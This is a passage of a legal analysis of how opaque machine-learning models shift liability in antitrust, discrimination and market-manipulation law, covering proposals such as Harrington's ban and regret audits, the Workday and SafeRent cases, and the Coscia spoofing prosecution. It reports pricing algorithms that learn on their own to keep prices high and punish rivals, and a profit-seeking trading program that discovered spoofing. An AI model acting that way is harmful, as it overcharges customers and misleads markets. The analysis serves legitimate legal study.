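- **Messenger.** People agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the plan.
- **Hub and spoke.** Competitors rely on the same vendor's algorithm.
- **Predictable agent.** Each firm independently adopts software that reacts to rivals in a predictable way, expecting the others to do the same.
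- **Autonomous machine.** Each firm gives its software a profit goal, and the software learns by itself to keep prices high.

A plaintiff must prove a human agreement in the messenger scenario and a commitment among the competitors in the hub-and-spoke scenario. The predictable-agent scenario involves no agreement, but a plaintiff may find evidence that managers wanted to soften competition. In the autonomous-machine scenario, there may be no agreement and no evidence of that intent. An opaque model helps a defendant most when a case could fit either of the last two scenarios, because a manager who wrote a rule to match every price cut knew what it would do, while one who trained a neural network can say he didn't know what it would do.

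Salil Mehra's *Antitrust and the Robo-Seller* (2016) argues that automated sellers make high prices easier to sustain because they detect and respond to price cuts faster than people do. It identifies three options for assigning responsibility: to the software, to the people who deploy it, or to nobody. Holding the deployer responsible seems the only sensible choice. A plaintiff would then have to prove only that the deployer used the software, and its opacity would not excuse its conduct. But the pricing itself would still be legal, because a person who set the same prices by hand, without an agreement, would not have broken the law either.

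Michal Gal's *Algorithms as Illegal Agreements* (2019) proposes broadening the idea of an agreement. Gal would add certain choices about algorithms to the "plus factors" that courts already look for. These choices include using the same algorithm or data as rivals although better ones are available, making an algorithm easy for rivals to read, and locking it so that it can't easily be changed. A plaintiff would have to prove that the firm made such a choice knowingly, could have avoided it, and had no good business reason for it.

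Judges could adopt this fairly modest change without new legislation. An opaque model would still help the defendant. A firm that bought a neural network because it forecasts demand well has a good business reason for using it, and can plausibly deny knowing that the network would learn to punish rivals. Gal's list also gives firms a legitimate reason for secrecy. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients not to disclose anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat the disclosure as a signal to competitors.

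Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and doesn't mention an agreement. But in *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. FTC* (1984), a federal appeals court ruled against the FTC, which had accused four makers of gasoline additives of softening competition through separate pricing practices. The court said that without an agreement, the FTC needed some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason.

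Under that ruling, intent and opacity both matter again. The FTC would have its strongest case against a firm that tested its model, saw that the model punished price cuts, and kept it for that reason. A firm that never tested its model would be in a better position. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so customers who overpaid could not use it to recover their money.

### Proposals that test the algorithm or the prices

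In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), Joseph Harrington proposes prohibiting certain pricing rules outright. He reasons that courts look for communication between competitors because they can't see the strategy in a manager's head, but they can examine an algorithm by reading its code or by feeding it prices and recording its responses. The prohibition would apply, regardless of agreement or intent, if an enforcer proved that the program rewards high prices and punishes low ones in a way that keeps prices above the competitive level.

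The forced price cut in Calvano and colleagues' experiment is almost exactly the test Harrington needs, and it works even on a model that no one can explain. Opacity would therefore protect a defendant much less under Harrington's approach than under Gal's proposal or Section 5, as long as the enforcer can get a working copy of the model. A firm could still escape liability by overwriting its model every week.

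The more serious difficulty is deciding which responses to ban. A store that matches a rival's discount to compete looks the same, for a day or two, as one that is punishing the rival. Punishment is even harder to detect with language models. In Fish and colleagues' more collusive markets, when one firm cut its price by ten cents, the other cut its own by only about one cent on average. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini agents pushed prices up, but once prices had settled, they responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. A test for punishment might therefore clear a program that was keeping prices high.

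Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can approach the monopoly level even when neither seller's algorithm contains a threat to retaliate. One seller uses a standard learning algorithm, and the other chooses a fixed pattern of prices that does well against it. Harrington's ban would have to extend well beyond retaliation to cover that case.

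In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose auditing a seller's pricing data without inspecting its model. Their test measures regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by replacing one of its usual prices with another, given what its rivals actually charged. In Lee's four-firm market, each firm earns 0.20 per period when all of them charge the monopoly price of 2.05. A firm that charged 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34. A firm that repeatedly passes up that extra 0.14 is probably not competing, and it would fail the audit.

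The enforcer would need to prove only that regret was too high, without showing an agreement, a motive or even a punishment. An opaque model doesn't help the seller against this test, but uncertainty about the seller's costs does, because the audit has to allow for any cost the seller might plausibly have. Under the demand formula, a firm whose product cost about 1.75 to make, instead of 1, would do best by charging 2.05 when its rivals charge 2.05. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) confirms in experiments that a regulator that knows very little about a seller's costs may miss prices above the competitive level.

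The seller also has to keep suitable records. The original audit worked only for algorithms that had some chance of choosing every permitted price, because otherwise the data would not show how customers respond to other prices. The refined version relaxes this requirement, so a seller would not have to keep charging prices it knows to be bad.

Of these proposals, the audit does most to remove the advantage of opacity, but it also departs furthest from current law. A shopkeeper who keeps prices high because she expects her only rival to match any cut would also fail the audit, although her conduct is legal. Legislators would have to decide whether to prohibit her conduct too or hold software to a stricter standard than people.

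### The same conduct under EU law

Article 101 of the EU treaty is somewhat broader than Section 1 because it covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, but it still requires some form of contact or coordination between firms. The Court of Justice allows a company to adapt intelligently to what its competitors do and are likely to do. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the Court held that parallel prices prove coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation. Two algorithms separately learning to keep prices high is such an explanation, so Article 101 leaves much the same gap as Section 1.

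Once the European Commission has proved coordination, a company gains little by saying that it didn't know what its model was doing, because the Commission can fine it for breaking the rules negligently. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also treat an algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it.

Article 102, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, offers another route because it requires neither an agreement nor intent. Several firms can be dominant together if they act as one on the market. *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), published by The Culled Criterion, a news site that uses AI to help write its articles, reports that Commission guidelines of September 3, 2026 allow shared pricing algorithms to support a finding of joint dominance. This would help more against hotels that use the same pricing vendor than against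 firms whose separate programs learned to collude.

An Article 102 case requires proof of abuse as well as dominance. The new guidelines concern abuses that exclude competitors, whereas tacit collusion harms customers by overcharging them. The Commission would have to prove that the prices themselves were unfair, usually by comparing them with costs or with prices in similar markets. An opaque model would not hide those prices, but the Commission has rarely brought such cases because it is hard to say when a high price becomes unlawful.

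## Discrimination claims when a model makes the decision

Customers who can't prove an agreement have no claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, however much they overpaid. Victims of discrimination are often better placed, because US law gives many of them a claim that doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. A woman rejected by a hiring model can sue for disparate treatment, which requires proof of intent, or for disparate impact, if the model burdens women more than men without sufficient justification. An opaque model protects the employer well against the first claim but less well against the second. Since April 2025, however, the federal government has been abandoning disparate impact, which makes opacity more valuable to employers again.

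### Disparate treatment and proxies

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, forbids employers from treating people worse "because of" their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A separate statute covers age. Discrimination is easy to prove when someone has programmed the software to use a protected trait. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, accused the tutoring company iTutorGroup of programming its application system to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant reapplied with a more recent birth date and got an interview. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000.

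A machine-learning model can produce a similar result without anyone writing such a rule. Suppose the employer with the sales network deletes sex from its data but keeps employment gaps, which 30 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men have. In the past, people with gaps sold less, perhaps because managers gave them worse territories. If the network learns to reject everyone with a gap, 90 percent of the men will pass but only 70 percent of the women will.

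The gap is a proxy, a variable that stands in for another. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* gives other examples from current litigation, such as years of experience as a proxy for age and schools as a proxy for race. Deleting one proxy may not help much, because a network can combine dozens of weaker ones.

Whether a proxy amounts to disparate treatment depends on why the employer uses it. An employer is liable for disparate treatment if it screens for employment gaps in order to keep women out, but not if it has no idea what the network learned. The case is harder when an employer discovers the pattern and keeps the network because it predicts sales. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans that heavily favored men, holding that a discriminatory purpose means acting at least partly "because of"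 the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts look for much the same motive under Title VII.

This test requires what the *Model Penal Code* calls purpose, so even knowledge of the result isn't enough. Opacity therefore greatly helps an employer that is trying to exclude women, because the network can hide the employer's purpose. It does little for an employer without that purpose, which should win under this test even if it understands the network perfectly.

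Few employers admit to discriminating, so claimants usually rely on a procedure from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The applicant shows that she was qualified and that the employer rejected her and kept looking. The employer then has to give a nondiscriminatory reason, and she has to prove that this reason is a pretext. The employer can answer that its network scored her 41 and that it interviewed nobody below 60, and the manager who gives this reason may sincerely believe it. She can hardly show that it is false if no one knows what the score measures. Her best reply is that *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) requires the employer's explanation to be clear and reasonably specific, and a court could decide that a bare score is neither.

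In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst use the term "masking" for deliberately using a model to hide intentional discrimination. A prejudiced manager who understands how models learn could choose training data in which women did badly, or a definition of success that favors men. The manager could give an innocent explanation for either choice, and the model would then reject women. Barocas and Selbst expected most discriminatory models to result from biased data and carelessness rather than masking.

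The manager makes these choices before training begins, so masking doesn't require an opaque model. But opacity makes it harder for an outsider to trace the rejections back to those choices. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that if the employer keeps its files, the choices may be easier to prove than a recruiter's private prejudice.

### The three steps of disparate impact

The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test, and both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers. Although the lower courts found no intentional discrimination, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well.

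Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that attacks the doctrine, sets out the statutory test:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity."
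3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Step one usually begins with an impact ratio, like those in New York City's bias audits. Suppose 1,000 men and 500 women apply for sales jobs, and the network selects 300 of the men and 90 of the women. The selection rates are 30 percent and 18 percent, so the women's ratio is 18/30, or 0.6. That is well below the usual threshold of 0.8, the "four-fifths rule" in guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The network would have had to select 120 women to reach 0.8.

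The ratio alone can't rule out chance. Here the gap of 12 percentage points is about five standard errors, so chance is a very poor explanation. If the network had selected 30 of 100 men and 9 of 50 women, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the gap would be only about 1.6 standard errors, below the minimum of two that courts usually look for.

Nor does the ratio show what caused the gap. The employer might be filling two kinds of job:

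| Job | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Field sales | 240 of 600 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Telephone sales | 60 of 400 (15%) | 66 of 440 (15%) |
| Both together | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

In this version, the network selects men and women at the same rate for each job. The overall ratio is 0.6 only because most of the women applied for the job that was harder to get. The Supreme Court considered a related problem in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). The cannery workers at a salmon cannery were mostly nonwhite, and the staff in other jobs were mostly white. The Court held that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the imbalance.

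The ratio also doesn't measure intent, and it doesn't establish that the employer broke the law, because steps two and three are still to come. Nor does a ratio above 0.8 prove the employer innocent. If the network selected 3,000 of 10,000 men and 1,275 of 5,000 women, the ratio would be 0.85, but the gap would be far too large to attribute to chance.

A claimant must usually identify a specific practice, but the 1991 statute lets her challenge a decision-making process as a whole if she shows that its elements can't be separated for analysis. An opaque model fits that description rather well, since she can't tell which variable caused the harm. At step one, an opaque model therefore gives the employer little protection as long as the claimant can get the selection figures.

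### How opacity returns at steps two and three

At step two the employer has the burden of proof. An employer that can't explain its model can still test whether the model's scores predict sales. Whether opacity helps the employer at this step depends on whether courts accept such a correlation as sufficient. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich argue that they shouldn't. *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (Ajunwa, 2020) reports that they would require the employer to show that the scores explain job performance and are not merely correlated with it. Under that rule, using an opaque model would put the employer at a disadvantage in court.

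A correlation can also be misleading. The employer in the example has sales figures for the 390 applicants it selected but not for the 1,110 it turned away. If managers gave women worse territories, the network may be predicting the effect of those assignments rather than ability. An applicant's expert could look for both problems, but only after the employer hands over its records.

At step three the burden moves back to the claimant, and opacity helps the employer more. Two networks can predict sales equally well and still select different people, because many patterns in the data are about equally useful for prediction. One might select 90 women and another 115. An employer can check this by training and comparing a few dozen versions, but a claimant without the data and the training procedure can only suggest that a better version probably exists. The statute also refers to an employer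 that "refuses" an alternative, so a company that never searched for one can reply that nobody offered it one.

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Black, Koepke and colleagues, proposes a legal duty for companies to make a reasonable search for such algorithms. Cofone and Strandburg propose that strong disparities between groups create a rebuttable presumption that the company must disclose more. Either proposal would give the company, which can compare its model with alternatives, a reason to do so.

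Disparate impact therefore replaces the chance that a court finds intent (q in the earlier formula) with the chance that the employer loses at step two or three. Opacity can still lower that chance, but mainly by keeping evidence from the claimant. A court can order the employer to hand that evidence over, which wouldn't help a claimant who had to prove an intention the employer never had.

### The Workday case

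The leading case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected for all of them. According to a May 2025 order from the court, four others who joined the suit described submitting hundreds of applications with almost no success.

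A long run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination on its own. If qualified applicants had a 2 percent chance of passing each initial screening, about 13 percent of them would still fail 100 times in a row. Mobley therefore needs figures for everyone who applied.

In the most prominent US case on hiring software, Workday argued that it was not the employer. Judge Rita Lin held in July 2024 that it could be liable as its customers' agent if they had delegated part of their hiring authority to its software (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024). After two rounds of motions to dismiss, the remaining claims were all for disparate impact, based on race, age and disability (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, 2026). New plaintiffs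 later added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law, and so far the case doesn't depend on what anyone at Workday intended.

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other rejected applicants aged 40 or over who choose to join. She found that they were challenging a single policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Workday then argued that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, a reading that two federal appeals courts had accepted, according to HR Dive. Lin rejected it in March 2026, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026)). No court has decided whether the software discriminates. The wider request for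 class certification was still pending early in 2026, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

A ruling on evidence from May 29, 2026 may matter more for opacity than any of these. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe three parts of it:

- **Bias tests.** Workday can withhold its own tests for bias, because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.
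- **Applicant data.** Workday doesn't have to produce its customers' applicant records, because it has no legal right to obtain them on demand.
- **Workforce reports.** Workday must produce reports on its own workforce that it prepared for the government. It uses the same tools itself, so the reports bear on what it knew about possible disparities.

CDF Labor Law (2026) traces the ruling on applicant data to Workday's standard contract, under which each customer owns its content. Some customers that received subpoenas had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. The plaintiffs need the selection figures for step one, but Workday and these customers each refer them to the other. The judge encouraged the parties to work this out.

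The ruling on bias tests affects the later steps. According to a statement quoted by Houston Harbaugh, Workday limited access to the tests, their data and their code to people who needed them for legal advice. DLA Piper advises employers to consider a privileged review for their bias audits, and the ruling suggests that such a review can keep the findings from claimants. Privilege has a legitimate purpose here, since companies might test less if they had to give every bad result to their opponents. But the judge also held that Workday could mention its testing in a public fact sheet without giving up the privilege. That seems generous, because the mention may reassure customers and applicants who can't check it.

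If Workday wants to use its privileged test results as a defense at trial, it will normally have to disclose them. The plaintiffs can also try to run their own tests if they obtain the software and enough data.

### Tenant screening

*Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* concerned software that scores rental applicants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a federal housing voucher, was turned down for an apartment after SafeRent gave her a low score. She and the other plaintiffs alleged that the scores relied on credit history but did not account for vouchers, which pay much of the rent. They argued that this burdened Black and Hispanic applicants more. In 2023 a federal judge let disparate-impact claims proceed against SafeRent, although landlords made the final decisions.

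SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the judge approved the deal in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not score applicants with vouchers unless an independent organization has validated the score. Like RealPage's settlement, this one does not require anyone to explain an individual output. Because the case settled, the court never ruled on whether SafeRent could have justified its scores at step two.

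### Ajunwa's proposal

Ajunwa thinks both kinds of claim fail applicants, because employers are too sophisticated to leave clear evidence of disparate treatment and courts disagree about which statistics are enough to show disparate impact. She proposes a third claim, discrimination per se, modeled on negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety law can itself establish negligence. In an early Minnesota case, a drugstore clerk sold poison without the label a statute required, and the buyer died. Because breaking the statute established negligence, the court didn't have to consider how careful the clerk had otherwise been.

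The proposal would let a claimant argue that a practice, such as relying on harmful proxies, is so egregious that the employer should have to prove it isn't discriminatory. Also, if the law required employers to audit their hiring systems, willful failure to audit and correct one would be prima facie evidence of discriminatory intent, which is enough to prove intent unless the employer rebuts it. Ajunwa argues that this is fair because an employer with an in-house model is the only party that could know about the bias.

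She answers two objections. The first is that nobody knows when the doctrine would apply. She replies that courts would work this out case by case, as they do with any new doctrine. The second is that the doctrine would burden employers too heavily. She replies that automated hiring saves them money and that they already have to supervise human recruiters. The second reply is persuasive for a large company with its own data scientists, but less so for a small business that rents a vendor's tool and may have too few applicants for a meaningful audit.

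A more basic objection is that failing to audit looks like negligence or recklessness, not intent. This matters because Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. Under the proposal, an employer that forgot to run an audit could face the same damages as one that set out to exclude women, although it could try to rebut the evidence. The audit part of the proposal also depends on laws that require audits, such as New York City's, and these are rare.

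Even so, the proposal is well suited to opacity that results from never testing the network. An auditor can count whom a network selects without explaining how it works, so the employer couldn't defend itself by saying that the network is inscrutable. The proposal would be less effective against an employer that audits its network under legal privilege and keeps the result secret, unless courts also enforced the duty to correct.

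### The case against impact liability

Critics say disparate-impact law pushes employers toward quotas. The Office of Legal Counsel relies heavily on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven did better than others on the fire department's promotion exam. Fearing a disparate-impact suit, the city threw out the results. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose such a suit. Justice Scalia wrote separately that disparate-impact law places "a racial thumb on the scales".

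The opinion adds that nearly every job qualification burdens some group more than another, so a cautious employer will always be monitoring its results for each group. This concern isn't merely partisan. When the Supreme Court extended disparate impact to housing in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), it warned that liability based on statistics alone could lead defendants to adopt quotas.

In the sales example, the employer could raise its ratio from 0.6 to 0.8 by selecting 30 more women regardless of their scores. This would probably cost less than a proper validation study, but it would be disparate treatment of any men they displaced. An employer has more reason to adjust the results when its model is too opaque to justify at step two. *Ricci* shows that a real employer has reacted this way, but not how often others do.

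But the statute doesn't make employers liable for a bad ratio alone. An employer can defend a job-related model, and it has better fixes available than a quota. It could stop penalizing any applicant for employment gaps, or train the network on sales adjusted for territory. So the strength of the quota argument depends a good deal on how expensive and unpredictable the step-two defense is. Clearer validation standards would answer part of the objection without abolishing the claim.

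The opinion is stricter about such fixes, treating even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If courts adopted that view, an employer that tested its network, found a racial disparity and corrected it would risk a disparate-treatment suit. An employer that never tested would be safer, which would give employers a direct incentive to keep their models opaque.

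### The federal retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". *Trump’s Executive Order*, a critical account by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, says the order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to ask courts to lift existing orders based on the theory. Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* notes that an executive order generally doesn't change the law, and that courts have the final say on what each statute covers. The order's practical effect therefore depends on who besides federal agencies can sue.

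**Employment.** In September 2025 the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to Dorsey's *Disparate Impact Liability* (2025). The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026 concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and that disparate impact is valid only as a way to "smoke out" likely intentional discrimination. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling. Title VII still contains the three steps, and HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) says that private plaintiffs can still use them.

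The EEOC's withdrawal makes opacity more valuable to employers, mainly because discrimination is less likely to be detected. The agency can demand an employer's records during an investigation, while an applicant who sues alone has to survive a motion to dismiss before discovery. This difference matters most when the harm is visible only in the employer's own figures.

The opinion would go further if courts accepted it. They would presume that selection procedures are job-related and rule against an employer only if the practice had no plausible connection to the job. A network trained to predict sales would almost always pass that test. Claimants would also have to support their account of causation when they file suit and prove that an equally effective alternative exists. The statute as written puts the burden of proving business necessity on employers, which is hard to reconcile with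 a presumption in their favor. If an employer fails to meet that burden, a claimant can win without proposing any alternative. The changes would give employers good reason to prefer a model that outsiders can't examine or retrain.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, such as many hospitals, schools and transit systems. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules on December 10, 2025. HR Law Watch reports similar final rules from the Department of Transportation on June 10, 2026 and the Department of Labor on July 1. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program expects other agencies to follow because the Justice Department reviews their Title VI rules.

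The Justice Department's retreat from disparate-impact liability has the greatest effect under Title VI. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private plaintiffs have been unable to sue over disparate impact under that law, which left enforcement to federal agencies. A transit authority that uses an opaque model to plan its routes now faces little risk of liability under Title VI unless someone can prove intent. The department's rule does allow the use of "data on disparate outcomes to help prove intentional discrimination", as quoted in National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability*, and those data may be most of the evidence available when the model is opaque.

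In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule removing disparate impact from its regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). Fair housing groups sued on May 27 (Casey, *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*, 2026) but didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The rule took effect on July 21, and the parties will be filing briefs into January 2027.

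Private borrowers are in a weaker position than job applicants because the credit statute doesn't spell out a disparate-impact test. The plaintiffs argue that Congress intended one anyway. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that two of the plaintiffs sell statistical analysis and software for fair-lending compliance. They have an obvious commercial interest, but their involvement also suggests that lenders will probably know less about their models under the rule, because lenders that no longer fear disparate-impact claims have less reason to pay for testing. The main bank regulator has also dropped disparate impact from its guidance to examiners, according to Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*.

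The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed repealing its disparate-impact rules on January 14, 2026. The repeal was still a proposal in late April, when *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) described it. HUD's stated reason is that courts, not agencies, should interpret the Fair Housing Act, according to NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court had already interpreted the Act to allow disparate-impact claims, so tenants could still bring a case like the one against SafeRent. After a repeal, they would lose HUD's written version of the three steps, and courts could decide how much a landlord has to explain. Opacity would become more valuable to landlords only if courts chose a test that was easier for them to meet.

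### States that look at intent and states that look at effects

State law is now an important limit on how much a company can gain from the federal changes.

| State | Rule for automated decisions | Effect on the value of opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Since January 2026, its AI law has prohibited deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. | High, because the state has to prove a purpose |
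| California | Since October 2025, employment rules have expressly covered automated systems and their discriminatory effects. Employers must keep the systems' data for four years. | Lower, because intent is unnecessary and records survive |
| New Jersey | Rules from December 2025 set out disparate-impact claims in areas including employment, housing and lending. | Lower, though claimants still need evidence about the model |

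The Texas law gives companies some reason to examine their models, because a company that finds a violation through its own testing may have a defense. The state's attorney general can also demand a general description of a system's purpose, data and known limitations. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a company that honestly doesn't know why its model rejects more women has not broken it. Texans can still bring private claims under federal law.

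Under California's rules, an employer's efforts to test for bias, or its failure to make any, can count as evidence when a court considers a claim or defense. This is milder than Ajunwa's proposal, since failing to test doesn't create a presumption of intent, but an employer can still be hurt by not having tested. The rules also make testing under privilege less attractive, because an employer can't easily get credit for results that it refuses to show.

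Colorado is harder to classify. Its 2024 AI act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful effects that nobody intended, and to assess their systems regularly. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026 under pressure to rewrite it, so the original text is a better guide to what a state could require than to what Colorado employers must do today. A duty of reasonable care would make opacity much less useful to an employer, which could hardly show care by saying it never examined its model.

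In lending, American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict rules. Massachusetts has already enforced its rules over a lender's use of a model. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general. She alleged, among other things, that Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

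Many companies use the same model across the country, so one state's law can affect applicants elsewhere. In June 2026 Judge Lin let claims against Workday proceed under California's employment discrimination law because the plaintiffs allege that the company designs and operates its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman and colleagues explain that, on this reasoning, it doesn't matter where the rejected applicant lives. If higher courts agree, someone in Texas could sue a California vendor under California law over a tool's discriminatory effects, even though Texas's own AI law would require proof of intent.

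## Market manipulation by trading algorithms

The US ban on spoofing defines the offense by what a trader intended when placing an order. It has no equivalent of the disparate-impact claim, which a job applicant may win without proving that an employer meant to discriminate. EU law on market manipulation depends more on the signals that an order sends to other traders.

### How prosecutors proved Coscia's intent

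Congress banned spoofing on US futures markets in 2010. It defined the offense as placing an order with "the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Michael Coscia was the first trader convicted under the ban, as Cleary Gottlieb (2017) noted. In the appeal court's opinion, Ripple (2017), in *United States v. Michael Coscia*, described one round of his trading in copper futures:

1. Coscia offered to sell five contracts at 32755, which was above the market price.
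2. His program placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. Demand seemed to be rising, and he sold his five contracts at 32755.
3. He then bid for five contracts at 32750, while the program placed sell orders for 184 contracts at 32770 and 32765.
4. Supply now seemed plentiful and the price fell. He bought his five contracts at 32750, and the program cancelled the large orders.

Each round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia ran tens of thousands of rounds over ten weeks and made $1.4 million. He received a three-year prison sentence.

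The prosecutors had to prove that Coscia already intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them, not just that he cancelled them later. Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders, so nothing distinguished his intent from theirs. Ripple replied that lawful orders are meant to trade if certain events occur. A fill-or-kill order, for example, is cancelled unless it can trade in full immediately, but the trader who places it wants it to trade.

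Much of the evidence came from the program's design. Coscia's programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that it cancelled the large orders after a set time, when one of them began to fill, or when the small order had filled completely. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 percent of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.08 percent of his large ones. Only 0.57 percent of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, versus 65 percent of large orders from other high-frequency traders.

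Ripple wrote that no single piece of evidence necessarily established spoofing, but that together the pieces were enough for a jury to find it. The cancellation rules were probably the most damaging evidence, because they showed that the plan to cancel the orders existed before the orders were placed.

### A program that learns to spoof

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper on governing AI in finance, reviews simulations in which nobody wrote rules telling the program to manipulate the market. In one of them, a trading program that learned by trial and error, with only the goal of maximizing profit, discovered spoofing as long as it could place and cancel limit orders, which are orders to trade at a set price or better. The fact that the deployer let the program cancel orders would prove very little in court, since ordinary market makers also need to cancel orders.

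If Coscia had used a program like that, the case against him would have looked quite different.

| Evidence against Coscia | If the program had learned the pattern |
|---|---|
| He asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" | He asked for profit |
| Park wrote three cancellation rules | There are no written rules, but an expert with a working copy can test when the program cancels |
| Park testified that the design avoided filling the large orders | Park can describe the goal, the permitted orders and any tests he ran |
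| Small orders traded far more often than large ones | The trading record is the same |
| He had no good explanation for the cancellation rules | He can truthfully say that nobody chose them |

Before the trial, regulators asked Coscia why the program protected only the large orders from being filled. He answered, "That's just how it was programmed." This answer was weak because he had commissioned the program, but it would be fairly good if the program had taught itself to trade that way.

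An expert could still test a working copy of the program by replaying the same market data twice and letting the small order fill in only one run. If the program cancels its large orders only in that run, it probably placed them to help the small order trade. That would show how the program makes money, but not that its owner wanted it to make money that way.

A further difficulty is that the statute requires an intent to cancel at the time the order is placed. A learned program may pick the most profitable action in each situation. It can place a large order and cancel it a moment later because the situation has changed, without ever having stored a plan to cancel. An expert might show that 99.9 percent of such orders end in cancellation. A court would then have to decide whether that amounts to an intent to cancel, and if so, whose.

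In a later spoofing case, the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. John Pacilio* (2023), Harnaik Lakhan, a colleague of the two defendants, testified that all three had placed orders to move the price, intending to cancel them. A firm that replaces its traders with a learned program has fewer such potential witnesses.

A firm's liability may depend most on what it learns after launching its algorithm. A firm that ignores a complaint about cancelled orders is probably reckless or worse. Recklessness isn't enough to violate the ban on spoofing, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, also has a broader anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, that covers reckless use of a manipulative device. The firm would find it much harder to defend itself under that rule. A firm that received no warning and had no reason to expect the pattern of cancellations would still have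 a good defense under both rules.

### Manipulation without cancelled orders

A program can also learn to manipulate prices with trades that it completes. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market in which several small trades move the price much more than one large trade of the same total size. A trade of v shares moves the price by

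θ × v^0.1

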